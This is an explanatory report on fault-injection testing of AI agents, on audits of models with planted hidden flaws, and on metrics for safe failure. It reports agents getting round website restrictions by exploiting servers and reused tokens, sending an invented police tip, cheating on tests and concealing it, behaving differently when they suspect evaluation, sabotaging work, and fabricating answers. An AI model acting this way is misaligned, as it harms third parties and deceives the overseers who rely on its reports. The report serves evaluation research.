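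Agents also meet obstacles that no tester put there. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. In most of them, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, a pattern Anthropic calls persistence.

When a practice form would not open, Claude used a real one. When a local government's map site required an access token, Claude found one in the site's configuration file and requested the data directly. It also used link-shortening services to get around a limit on the length of web addresses. In some cases it exploited basic software flaws to run commands on other organizations' servers. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal, but turned off live internet access in all its internal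 evaluations while it checked its safeguards.

Anthropic found these examples by searching records, so they can't show how often Claude stopped properly when something blocked it. Many came from evaluations, and Anthropic thinks clearer limits in the task descriptions might have prevented some. It also acknowledges that people give agents vague tasks every day.

In one of the cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip to a police website for unsolved murders. Unlike moving orders to another table, sending the tip could not be reversed, so the case could not have ended in a safe state once Claude had acted. An agent has to stop before it takes an action like this for the stop to be safe.

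*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an accidental fault injection in which a configuration mistake made a cybersecurity test impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the evaluation system, which set off a security alert. In a wider analysis of AISI's cybersecurity tests, every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. The models did not reliably admit this when asked afterward. A tester therefore can't take an agent's own report as proof that it stopped cleanly, and has to inspect what the agent left behind.

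### Models that recognize a test

Unlike a pressure sensor, a language model may infer from its instructions and surroundings that it is being tested, and respond to a fault differently as a result. If it stops safely only when it suspects a test, a good test result doesn't show that it will stop safely in real use.

Models now commonly suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports tests in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This doesn't prove that the model changed its behavior, since a model could consider the possibility and then act as it would have anyway.

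In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, changed little, from 57% to 53%. A tester who ran only the version with the line would have underestimated Fable 5.2's rate without the line by a factor of almost five.

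peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and chose the change of wording that looked most revealing in earlier work. Real tests rarely announce themselves so plainly. But Fable 5.2 also took almost no shortcuts in most of the other artificial environments, and then exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap.

Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside the model. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's behavioral audit records, a judge found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and linked them to a specific choice it made. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company published little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

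A model that thinks it is in a test can also behave worse. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behavior as important evidence even if the model seems to believe that nothing is real. A test result can therefore overstate or understate how often an agent will misbehave in service.

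Models may find injected faults especially easy to recognize as tests. Few developers would write two adjacent tests that require different answers from the same function for the same input, as some conflicting tasks in ImpossibleBench do. For the migration, a tester could copy a rejected order from a real incident into a realistic database, then repeat the test with a line telling the model that it is a test. If the model behaved very differently in the two sets of runs, the tester would have reason to distrust both. A small difference would be only mildly reassuring, because the model might have recognized the test without being told.

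### What the rules ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. High-risk uses include hiring and critical infrastructure, so an agent that reorganizes a shop's database would probably fall outside the rule. Developers may achieve robustness through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so these plans are optional. Article 14 comes closer to requiring a safe stop. It provides for a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state", but it doesn't define that state.

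Article 15 contains little about measurement. It requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and it requires developers to declare how accurate a system is, but not how often it fails safely. Under the Act, these duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

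The AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, is slightly more specific. It calls for developers to demonstrate that a system "can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits", and for safety metrics to reflect robustness and response times for failures. But it sets no time limit, pass mark or number of trials, and it lets developers choose the faults. A company could cite as evidence either the migration test or a much easier one, in which the bad order is in the first batch and the agent only has to stop.

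## Planting known defects in models to test the checks

An AI agent may pass a safety test because it doesn't have the flaw the test looks for, or because the test missed the flaw. Testers can use fault injection to measure how often the test misses flaws, by planting some in agents and counting how many it catches.

### Mutation testing

Software engineers use this idea to judge a program's tests. In *mutation testing*, a tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small bug, and runs the tests on every copy. These copies are called *mutants*, and the tests "kill" a mutant if at least one of them fails. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test could kill them. The formula in *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) leaves these out:

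Mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

Suppose the gas vessel's controller treats any negative reading as 0 and closes the valve at 6 bar or more. Its developers have two tests, one checking that the valve stays open at 5 bar and the other that it closes at 7 bar.

| Planted bug | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Closes at 6 bar or less | Killed by the 5 bar test |
| Closes at 8 bar or more | Killed by the 7 bar test |
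| Never closes | Killed by the 7 bar test |
| Closes only above 6 bar | Survives |
| Treats negative readings as 1 | Equivalent, since the valve stays open either way |

The score is 3/4, or 75%, and a third test at exactly 6 bar would raise it to 100%. But the controller could still lack a check for a stuck sensor, because mutation tools alter existing code and can't show that a check is missing.

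Some evidence suggests that mutants are a good stand-in for real bugs. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) analyzed almost 15 million mutants and past fixes of serious bugs. They concluded that mutation testing would have exposed a gap in the tests when developers introduced those bugs. But larger test suites tend to catch more mutants and more real bugs. According to *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), Papadakis and colleagues found only a weak correlation between mutation scores and real bugs caught once they allowed for the size of the test suite.

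*Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) cites research in which bugs planted by hand could be harder to catch than real ones, making tests look worse than they were.

In the 1970s, testers also used planted bugs to estimate how many real ones remained. If they planted 20 bugs and found 15 of them, along with 30 real bugs, they could estimate that they had also found three quarters of the real bugs, leaving about 10. This works only if planted and real bugs are equally easy to find.

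### Auditing games

The AI equivalent of a mutant is a *model organism*, a model that researchers train to have a known flaw. In an *auditing game*, other people who don't know what the flaw is try to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) proposed these games as a way to check audits.

In one test, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, pleasing its *reward model* (the program that scores a model's answers during training), and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered the objective. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), one technique that worked was to break down the model's activations into patterns that people can interpret and see which ones were active.

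People can play such a game only once, because afterward they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that played it many times. A single agent found the objective in only 13% of attempts, and tended to fixate on its early guesses even when they were wrong. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for looking inside the model and searching its training data were key to winning. Access also mattered in another game, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which auditors who could only query the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

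### AuditBench

A single auditing game tests an audit on only one flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 flawed models by planting each of 14 behaviors in four ways. The behaviors include flattering users, inventing citations and subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half the models learned their behavior from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. Within each half, the researchers used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to confess.

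An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat, plus having the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus choosing how the model's answers begin | 51.6% |
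| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from an automated auditor called Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

For the top three rows, a second model wrote widely varied prompts. Without those prompts, the same three techniques did no better than chat alone. The honesty tool did harm because models often reported flaws they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

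The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. Having models continue raw text exposed 87% of flaws in those trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, and 83% in those with the stronger. The overall rate of 58% implies a rate of about 31% for models trained on conversations. Models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment training were the hardest group, and no tool beat chat alone on them by more than 2.1 percentage points.

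A newer method trains models to report what they have learned. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) gives the method a 59% success rate on AuditBench, against 53% for the next-best method in the same comparison.

These figures don't include a false-alarm rate. Every AuditBench model has a planted flaw, and an investigator gets full credit even if its first nine guesses are wrong and the tenth is right. An investigator that would report a flaw in every sound model could still get a high score.

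### An audit with sound models included

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to hide it, and added two versions with no planted flaw. An automated auditor tested all five models, and a researcher who didn't know which was which reviewed the results. The researcher classified all five correctly within two hours.

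The automated auditor's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but lost this evidence when it summarized thousands of them. The researcher found the other two by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

The test used too few models to measure detection or false-alarm rates precisely. By the same calculation as for fault injection, the true detection rate could be as low as 37% after catching three out of three, and the false-alarm rate could be as high as 78% after no false alarms in two. Treutlein and colleagues claim only that their audit would probably catch a current Claude model that was openly sabotaging the company.

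### Asking the model

An auditor could also ask a model whether anything is wrong with it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested how well this works by planting a fault in a Claude model's activations. Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model answered a request to talk about a word such as "dust", then subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference represents the concept of dust. Lindsey added it to the model's activations during a conversation in which the model was told that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one.

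A response counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the injected concept, and then identified the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best injection strength and the best place in the network, so the rate for a typical injection would be lower. In one failure, the injected concept was "ocean" and the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

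The ordinary Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, but some versions trained to avoid refusing requests gave many. The wording of the question also mattered. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes 42% of the time with an injection and 20% of the time without one. In only 2 of the 50 injected trials did the answer suggest that it had noticed the concept.

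Raising the detection rate can also raise the false-alarm rate. *Latent Introspection* (2026) cites an experiment in which suppressing a model's tendency to refuse raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

Researchers disagree about what the model detects. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) separates noticing an injection from naming the injected concept, and argues that noticing doesn't depend on which concept was injected. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) asks whether models represent their own states or merely react to an irregularity. A model that only reacts to irregularities could still be useful as an alarm, but it may not react to a flaw it acquired in training, because the flaw may not seem irregular to it. Lindsey cautions that injection puts models in an unnatural situation and that it is unclear how the results carry over to ordinary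 ones.

### What a detection rate can support

A detection rate estimates the audit's coverage, which is the probability that the audit finds a flaw if the model has one. It is useful for comparing tools on the same models and for revealing blind spots. If an audit misses a planted flaw, we know that it doesn't catch every flaw of that kind.

Passing an audit is limited evidence that a model is sound. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have a serious hidden flaw, and an audit detects 58% of flaws and never flags a sound model. It will pass 942 models, of which 42, or 4.5%, are flawed. If it detects only 22%, the average across tools on AuditBench's hardest group, 8% of the models that pass will be flawed, compared with 10% without an audit. Nobody knows how many real models have such flaws.

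Nobody knows how common each kind of flaw is, either. AuditBench gives its 14 behaviors equal weight, but the results for them differ greatly:

| Planted behavior | Found with chat only | Found with Petri transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information when users might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |

If most natural flaws resembled the first behavior, chat alone would be the better audit, and if most resembled the second, adding the transcripts would be better. AuditBench has 896 runs per set of tools, but they cover only 14 behaviors, so a confidence bound that treated every run as independent would be much too tight.

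### Whether planted flaws are easier to find

Researchers usually plant a flaw by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which can leave obvious traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models' activations before and after such training while the models processed unrelated web text. An AI agent given the differences identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 models, compared with 39% for the best agent without them. The broad training that turns a model into a chatbot left few traces or none, so the 91% is probably a poor guide to how well the method would detect flaws that arise during ordinary training.

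Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in unrelated training data, which greatly reduced the traces in their tests. Szablewski and colleagues found this less dependable. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In eight comparisons using one detection tool, mixing in other data made the quirk harder to find in two, made it easier to find in two, and made little difference in four.

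Other ways of planting the quirks made more difference. The tool identified 41.1% of quirks in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% in models that had learned them from another quirky model's answers. Quirks were also often hard to find when the researchers had added them to the model's original training data, which is closer to how a flaw might arise naturally.

But crude planting can also make a flaw harder to find by damaging the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) describe models trained to answer only yes or no. When an auditor asked one to explain a decision, it gave no reasons. The researchers also audited 163 models with planted medical biases. Models biased by race revealed more about the bias when they had kept more of their medical knowledge, while models biased by gender revealed less when they had remained better at conversation.

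Wang and colleagues therefore propose checking that a flawed model still resembles the original in its knowledge, conversation and reasoning. They also suggest moving its weights partway back toward the original's. In one model, moving them a fifth of the way back left the bias about as strong. They acknowledge that a model could do well on these checks without being realistic, and that they found only correlations between realism and detection.

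### Learning how the flaws were planted

Auditors can also become good at finding planted flaws specifically. Anthropic acknowledges it used the game from Marks and colleagues both to develop and to test its agents, although it took steps to limit the effect. Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools on 12 of the AuditBench models, and their published results include models from that group.

Some tools may succeed by exposing the training data. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the investigator had it write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, much like those in its training examples, so the investigator knew what to test. A model that had picked up the same favoritism from millions of varied documents might not invent such users.

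The same problem affects models' reports about themselves. *Can LLMs Introspect?* cites a model that researchers trained specifically to notice injections. It detected 95.5% of them with no false alarms. The paper warns that such training may install a mechanism for that one task instead of revealing a general ability.

Sheshadri and colleagues respond that developers should test tools on models trained in many ways, since nobody knows which kind of training best represents future models. This makes it harder for a tool to succeed by exploiting one planting method, but researchers still choose all the methods.

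Anthropic also reports that its agents found notable behaviors in Claude Opus 4 before release that nobody had planted, including a tendency to drift into what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state. These findings can't provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many other behaviors the agents missed.

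## Separating failure behavior from general capability

An agent can do well in a fault injection test because it responds well to faults or just because it is good at the task, and a safety measurement has to distinguish the two. *Safetywashing* checks whether scores on a safety benchmark rise with general capability across many models. If they do, the benchmark is probably measuring capability. A benchmark without this correlation may still be useless, since random scores wouldn't correlate with capability either.

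Testers can also adjust the score for skill by dividing it by the fault-free score, subtracting the ordinary error rate, or calculating what share of the failures were safe. Each adjustment can favor the wrong system.

### Dividing by the fault-free score

If an agent solves 80% of its tasks normally and 60% with faults, it keeps 75% of its score. Iannillo and colleagues compare models by this ratio. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also uses it but caps it at 100%.

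The ratio of an agent's score with faults to its score without them can penalize the agent for being able to solve longer tasks. Suppose two agents respond to faults in the same way: 10% of tool calls fail, and any failed call ruins the task. The first agent can solve only two-call tasks, and it keeps 81% of its score. The second also solves an equal number of eight-call tasks. It keeps 81% of its score on the short tasks and 43% on the long ones, or 62% overall.

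Dividing by the fault-free score also requires that score to be stable, and for agents it often isn't. In Kraishan's experiments, two fault-free runs of the same task by Claude Haiku 4.5 ended in the same state 84.4% of the time, but for three of the other five models the figure was 41.7%. A tester who used one fault-free run as the standard would blame the faults for a lot of ordinary variation. Capping the ratio at 100% also biases it downward, because the cap lowers lucky results above 100% but leaves unlucky ones unchanged.

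For safety, the ratio's main flaw is that it counts honest failures and fabrications the same, since neither is a correct answer. An agent can even get credit for answering without evidence. When Iannillo and colleagues credited only runs with at least some appropriate tool use, the drop in task fulfillment grew from 58% to 63%.

### Subtracting the ordinary error rate

Researchers in image recognition faced the same problem several years earlier. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) damaged photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, in 15 ways, such as blur, snow and digital noise, each at five levels of severity. They then measured how often networks misidentified the main object.

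They scored each network against AlexNet, an older network, in two ways. For one type of damage, with E as the error rate and sums over the five levels:

Corruption error = Σ E / Σ E(AlexNet)

Relative corruption error = Σ (E − clean E) / Σ (E(AlexNet) − clean E(AlexNet))

The first formula, corruption error, compares how many mistakes the networks make on damaged pictures, while the second, relative corruption error, compares how many mistakes the damage adds. Suppose snow raises AlexNet's error rate from 43.5% to 80%, and a newer network's from 23.9% to 62%. The newer network's corruption error is 62/80, or 78%, because it makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on snowy pictures. Its relative corruption error is 38.1/36.5, or 104%, because snow added 38.1 percentage points to its error rate and only 36.5 to AlexNet's.

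The published averages over all 15 types of damage show the same pattern for ResNet-50:

| Network | Error on clean pictures | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that greater accuracy explained most of the apparent gain in robustness from AlexNet to ResNet. Some later designs improved on both measures. DenseNet-121 made slightly more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean pictures but lost less accuracy when the pictures were damaged, so the relative measure reflected something besides accuracy on clean pictures.

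One flaw in subtracting the clean error is that a network that guesses at random would get the best score in the table. Damaging the pictures wouldn't make its guesses any worse, so its relative corruption error would be zero.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed comparing each network with what its ordinary accuracy would predict. They fitted a curve, β, through the results of 78 networks with no special training for robustness, and defined

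Effective robustness = accuracy on the new pictures − β(accuracy on the standard pictures)

They tested 204 networks, mainly to see how the networks handled undamaged photographs from other sources. Accuracy on the standard pictures predicted accuracy on the new ones very well, and almost perfectly for one collection that reproduced the original test. Most techniques meant to make networks more robust raised accuracy on the new pictures little or not at all beyond what was predicted. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in some cases, usually by one or two percentage points among the most accurate networks.

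A model's ordinary accuracy doesn't always predict how well it does on new pictures. CLIP models, which learn from pictures paired with text, do much better on them than their ordinary accuracy would suggest. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) cites experiments that rule out the size of CLIP's training set as the reason.

Effective robustness can be misleading too. Networks trained to resist deliberate attacks were on average 6.7 points more accurate on difficult video frames than predicted from their ordinary accuracy. But the training had lowered their ordinary accuracy, and therefore the prediction. On the same frames, they were 8.5 points less accurate than similar networks without this training. Taori and colleagues therefore require a useful technique to improve both effective robustness and accuracy on the new pictures.

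The researchers also found that resistance to artificial damage was a poor predictor of effective robustness on new photographs, with a correlation of 0.24. Blurring images and adding noise are convenient, like flipping bits, but they did not represent the differences found in other photo collections.

Nobody has yet tested enough agents under the same tool faults to fit a reliable curve of this kind. Kaynar and colleagues tested four.

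### Counting the safe failures

A different approach is to look only at the failures. If an agent gets 40 runs wrong and reports in 30 of them that it has no result, 75% of its failures are honest. This figure is attractive as a measure of safety because an agent can't raise it just by solving more tasks.

The next table applies it to the faulted runs of Kaynar and colleagues. The last column is calculated from their figures, and they did not publish it.

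| Model | Correct | Honest failure | Fabrication | Honest share of incorrect runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% | 49% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly more than three times as often as the smallest Llama model but was less likely to admit when it was wrong. The larger Llama model answered correctly 1.7 times as often as the smaller one, yet its honest share was only four points higher. Both results suggest that the honest share reflects something other than skill.

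Four models are too few to prove much, however. Without Haiku, the honest share would rise with correct answers, and a reader might reasonably conclude that it was just another measure of skill. Each figure comes from 525 runs, but running the same models more times would not make up for the small number of models.

Stronger models' remaining failures may also be harder cases. Suppose agents X and Y both admit 90% of their failures after an error message and 50% of their failures after truncated data. X fails in 40 runs with error messages and 20 with truncated data, so it admits 46 of 60 failures, or 77%. Y is better at working around error messages and fails in only 10 of those runs, along with 20 with truncated data, so it admits 19 of 30, or 63%. Y admits a smaller share of its failures even though it is just as honest about each kind and fabricates less often.

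Across the four models, the honest share varied enough between faults for this to matter, from 37% with truncated data to 86% with a locked database. This could account for some of Haiku's low share, but probably not all, since DeepSeek-V4 failed nearly as often and had the highest share of the four.

Kaynar and colleagues also apply the label "honest failure" generously, counting runs in which the agent gave no answer. An agent that used up its 20 steps without answering would get the same credit as one that explained the problem.

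Changing one thing about a model gives better evidence than comparing different models. When the researchers stopped the four agents from writing out their reasoning, the rate of correct answers barely changed, but the honest share fell from 68% to 53%.

### Improving the score by giving up

The honest share resembles the safe failure fraction in IEC 61508, since both divide the less harmful failures by all failures. Both can also be inflated. A manufacturer can raise the safe failure fraction by adding needless shutdowns, and a developer can raise the honest share by training an agent to give up on tasks it could have solved.

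The honest share can't show whether an agent has become safer or only less useful. If Haiku gave up on half the tasks it now answers correctly, its honest share would rise from 49% to 72%, although it would fabricate just as often as before. The monitor that Kaynar and colleagues added also raised Haiku's honest share to 72%, but it cut fabrications by 6.9 percentage points and reduced correct answers by 5.7 points.

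The share of a model's failures that are honest can fall when the model becomes more capable. If DeepSeek-V4 learned to solve half the tasks on which it now fails honestly, and still fabricated as often as before, its honest share would fall from 83% to 71%.

Pan and colleagues argue that declining to answer should count as a reliable response when a system recognizes that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported. That seems right, but the credit has to depend on whether the system had a good reason to decline. Testers can check this by including runs with no fault and runs where the fault goes away on a retry, then counting how often the system gives up on them.

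They should also report fabrications as a share of all faulted runs, because a system can't improve that figure by giving up on solvable tasks. Similarly, IEC 61508 limits the absolute rate of dangerous failures as well as the safe failure fraction.

One of the safety scores that Rabanser and colleagues use can make an agent look safer when it breaks more rules, because the score ignores how often violations occur. It measures the average severity of violations across only the tasks that have one, giving minor violations a weight of 0.25 and severe ones a weight of 1. An agent with one severe violation in 100 tasks has an average severity of 1. If it also commits minor violations in three other tasks, the average falls to 0.44. Rabanser and colleagues correct for this in their combined safety score by multiplying the average by the share of tasks with a violation. In this example, the product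 rises from 0.01 to 0.0175.

### Faults that are too easy or too hard

Rabanser and colleagues set out to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They define twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changes to data formats and rewording of the instructions |
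| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher on tasks that succeed, and a score combining both |
| Safety | How often the agent violates rules, and how severely |

For example, outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1. An agent that has a 60% chance of solving each task scores 0.04. Both are 60% accurate, but only the first allows its users to learn which tasks they can give it.

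One study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on customer service tasks and almost none on open-ended research tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Tool faults seemed to have little effect on the agents. Most models scored close to the maximum for fault robustness, and rewording the instructions revealed much clearer differences between them.

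Iannillo and colleagues got a very different result, with average scores falling by 60% under faults. They compared gpt-oss models with 20 billion and 120 billion weights and found no sign that the larger one kept more of its fault-free score. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from about −0.39 to 0.37 on a ratio that normally lies between 0 and 1, so even a fairly large effect of model size could have gone undetected. Under faults, the larger model completed 91.1% of its runs and the smaller one 95.6%, but about half of that gap existed without faults. The larger model also received more faults per run, 4.6 on average compared with 3.9.

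The two models differed more in size than in skill. On runs they completed without faults, they averaged 8.37 and 8.13 out of 10, so the larger one had little extra ability on these tasks that could have helped it.

The severity of the faults explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. Rabanser and colleagues' injector selects 20% of calls, but according to their pseudocode, it retries each one up to three times before passing a fault to the agent. The three retries succeed 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, so all three fail in 10.5% of cases. About 2% of calls therefore return a fault, and an agent that makes ten calls has a 19% chance of encountering any. About 90% of the faults are explicit errors such as timeouts, and 5% are incomplete data.

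Iannillo and colleagues' injector usually left the agent with no working tools, so hardly any agent, even a very capable one, can keep its score under it. Nearly any agent can keep its score under the other injector. Neither result shows how much skill helps when a fault is serious but the agent can work around it.

The two studies also score runs differently, which widens the gap between them. Rabanser and colleagues counted only whether the agent succeeded, so an agent that reached the right answer after a clumsy recovery got full credit. Iannillo and colleagues used a ten-point scale and gave a zero to runs that didn't finish. On that scale, 56% of faulted runs lost some quality without failing completely.

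The tasks of Kaynar and colleagues lie between these extremes, since each has another route to the answer. The rate of correct answers on them ranged from 18.9% to 67.6%, which suggests that skill matters a great deal when recovery is possible but not automatic. Some of that range must reflect ordinary ability, but the published results don't include the fault-free runs needed to measure how much.

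### Will capability solve the problem?

Users care how often an agent misleads them, not what share of its failures are honest. If an agent failed in only 1% of faulted runs but fabricated every time it failed, none of its failures would be honest, yet it would mislead users less than a fifth as often as DeepSeek-V4. If models keep improving, failures could become so rare that their type hardly matters.

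Handling faults is also partly a matter of skill. To notice truncated data, an agent has to realize that a year's sales should cover more than six months. In Kaynar and colleagues' study, every model fabricated more when the researchers stopped it from writing out its reasoning. When they let agents repair file permissions, DeepSeek-V4 recovered in most runs, while the smallest Llama model's recovery rate rose from 0% to only 4.2%. Rabanser and colleagues found that the most capable model from each company also followed the rules best.

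More reasoning doesn't always help. Kraishan compared three reasoning models, which reason at length before answering, with similar models from the same families that don't. The reasoning models were 10.4 percentage points more likely to change their next action after a fault, but 9.3 points less likely to treat the faulty result as a problem. The two groups recovered about equally often. The judge may have missed problems that a reasoning model detected but didn't report, and three pairs of models are too few to support a general rule.

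Rabanser and colleagues agree that a perfectly accurate agent would also be reliable, but say that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They expect this to continue because researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve. People are also likely to give agents harder work. Agents need to be more reliable as they act with less supervision. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

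More capable models could therefore fabricate less per task, but their remaining fabrications could be harder to catch. Even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of its runs with truncated data, where an agent may have no sign that anything is missing.

Models with similar skill can differ greatly in how they fail. DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had correct-answer rates within five percentage points of each other, but Haiku fabricated more than three times as often. A company choosing between them would need to measure fabrications directly, because the difference barely shows in their success rates.
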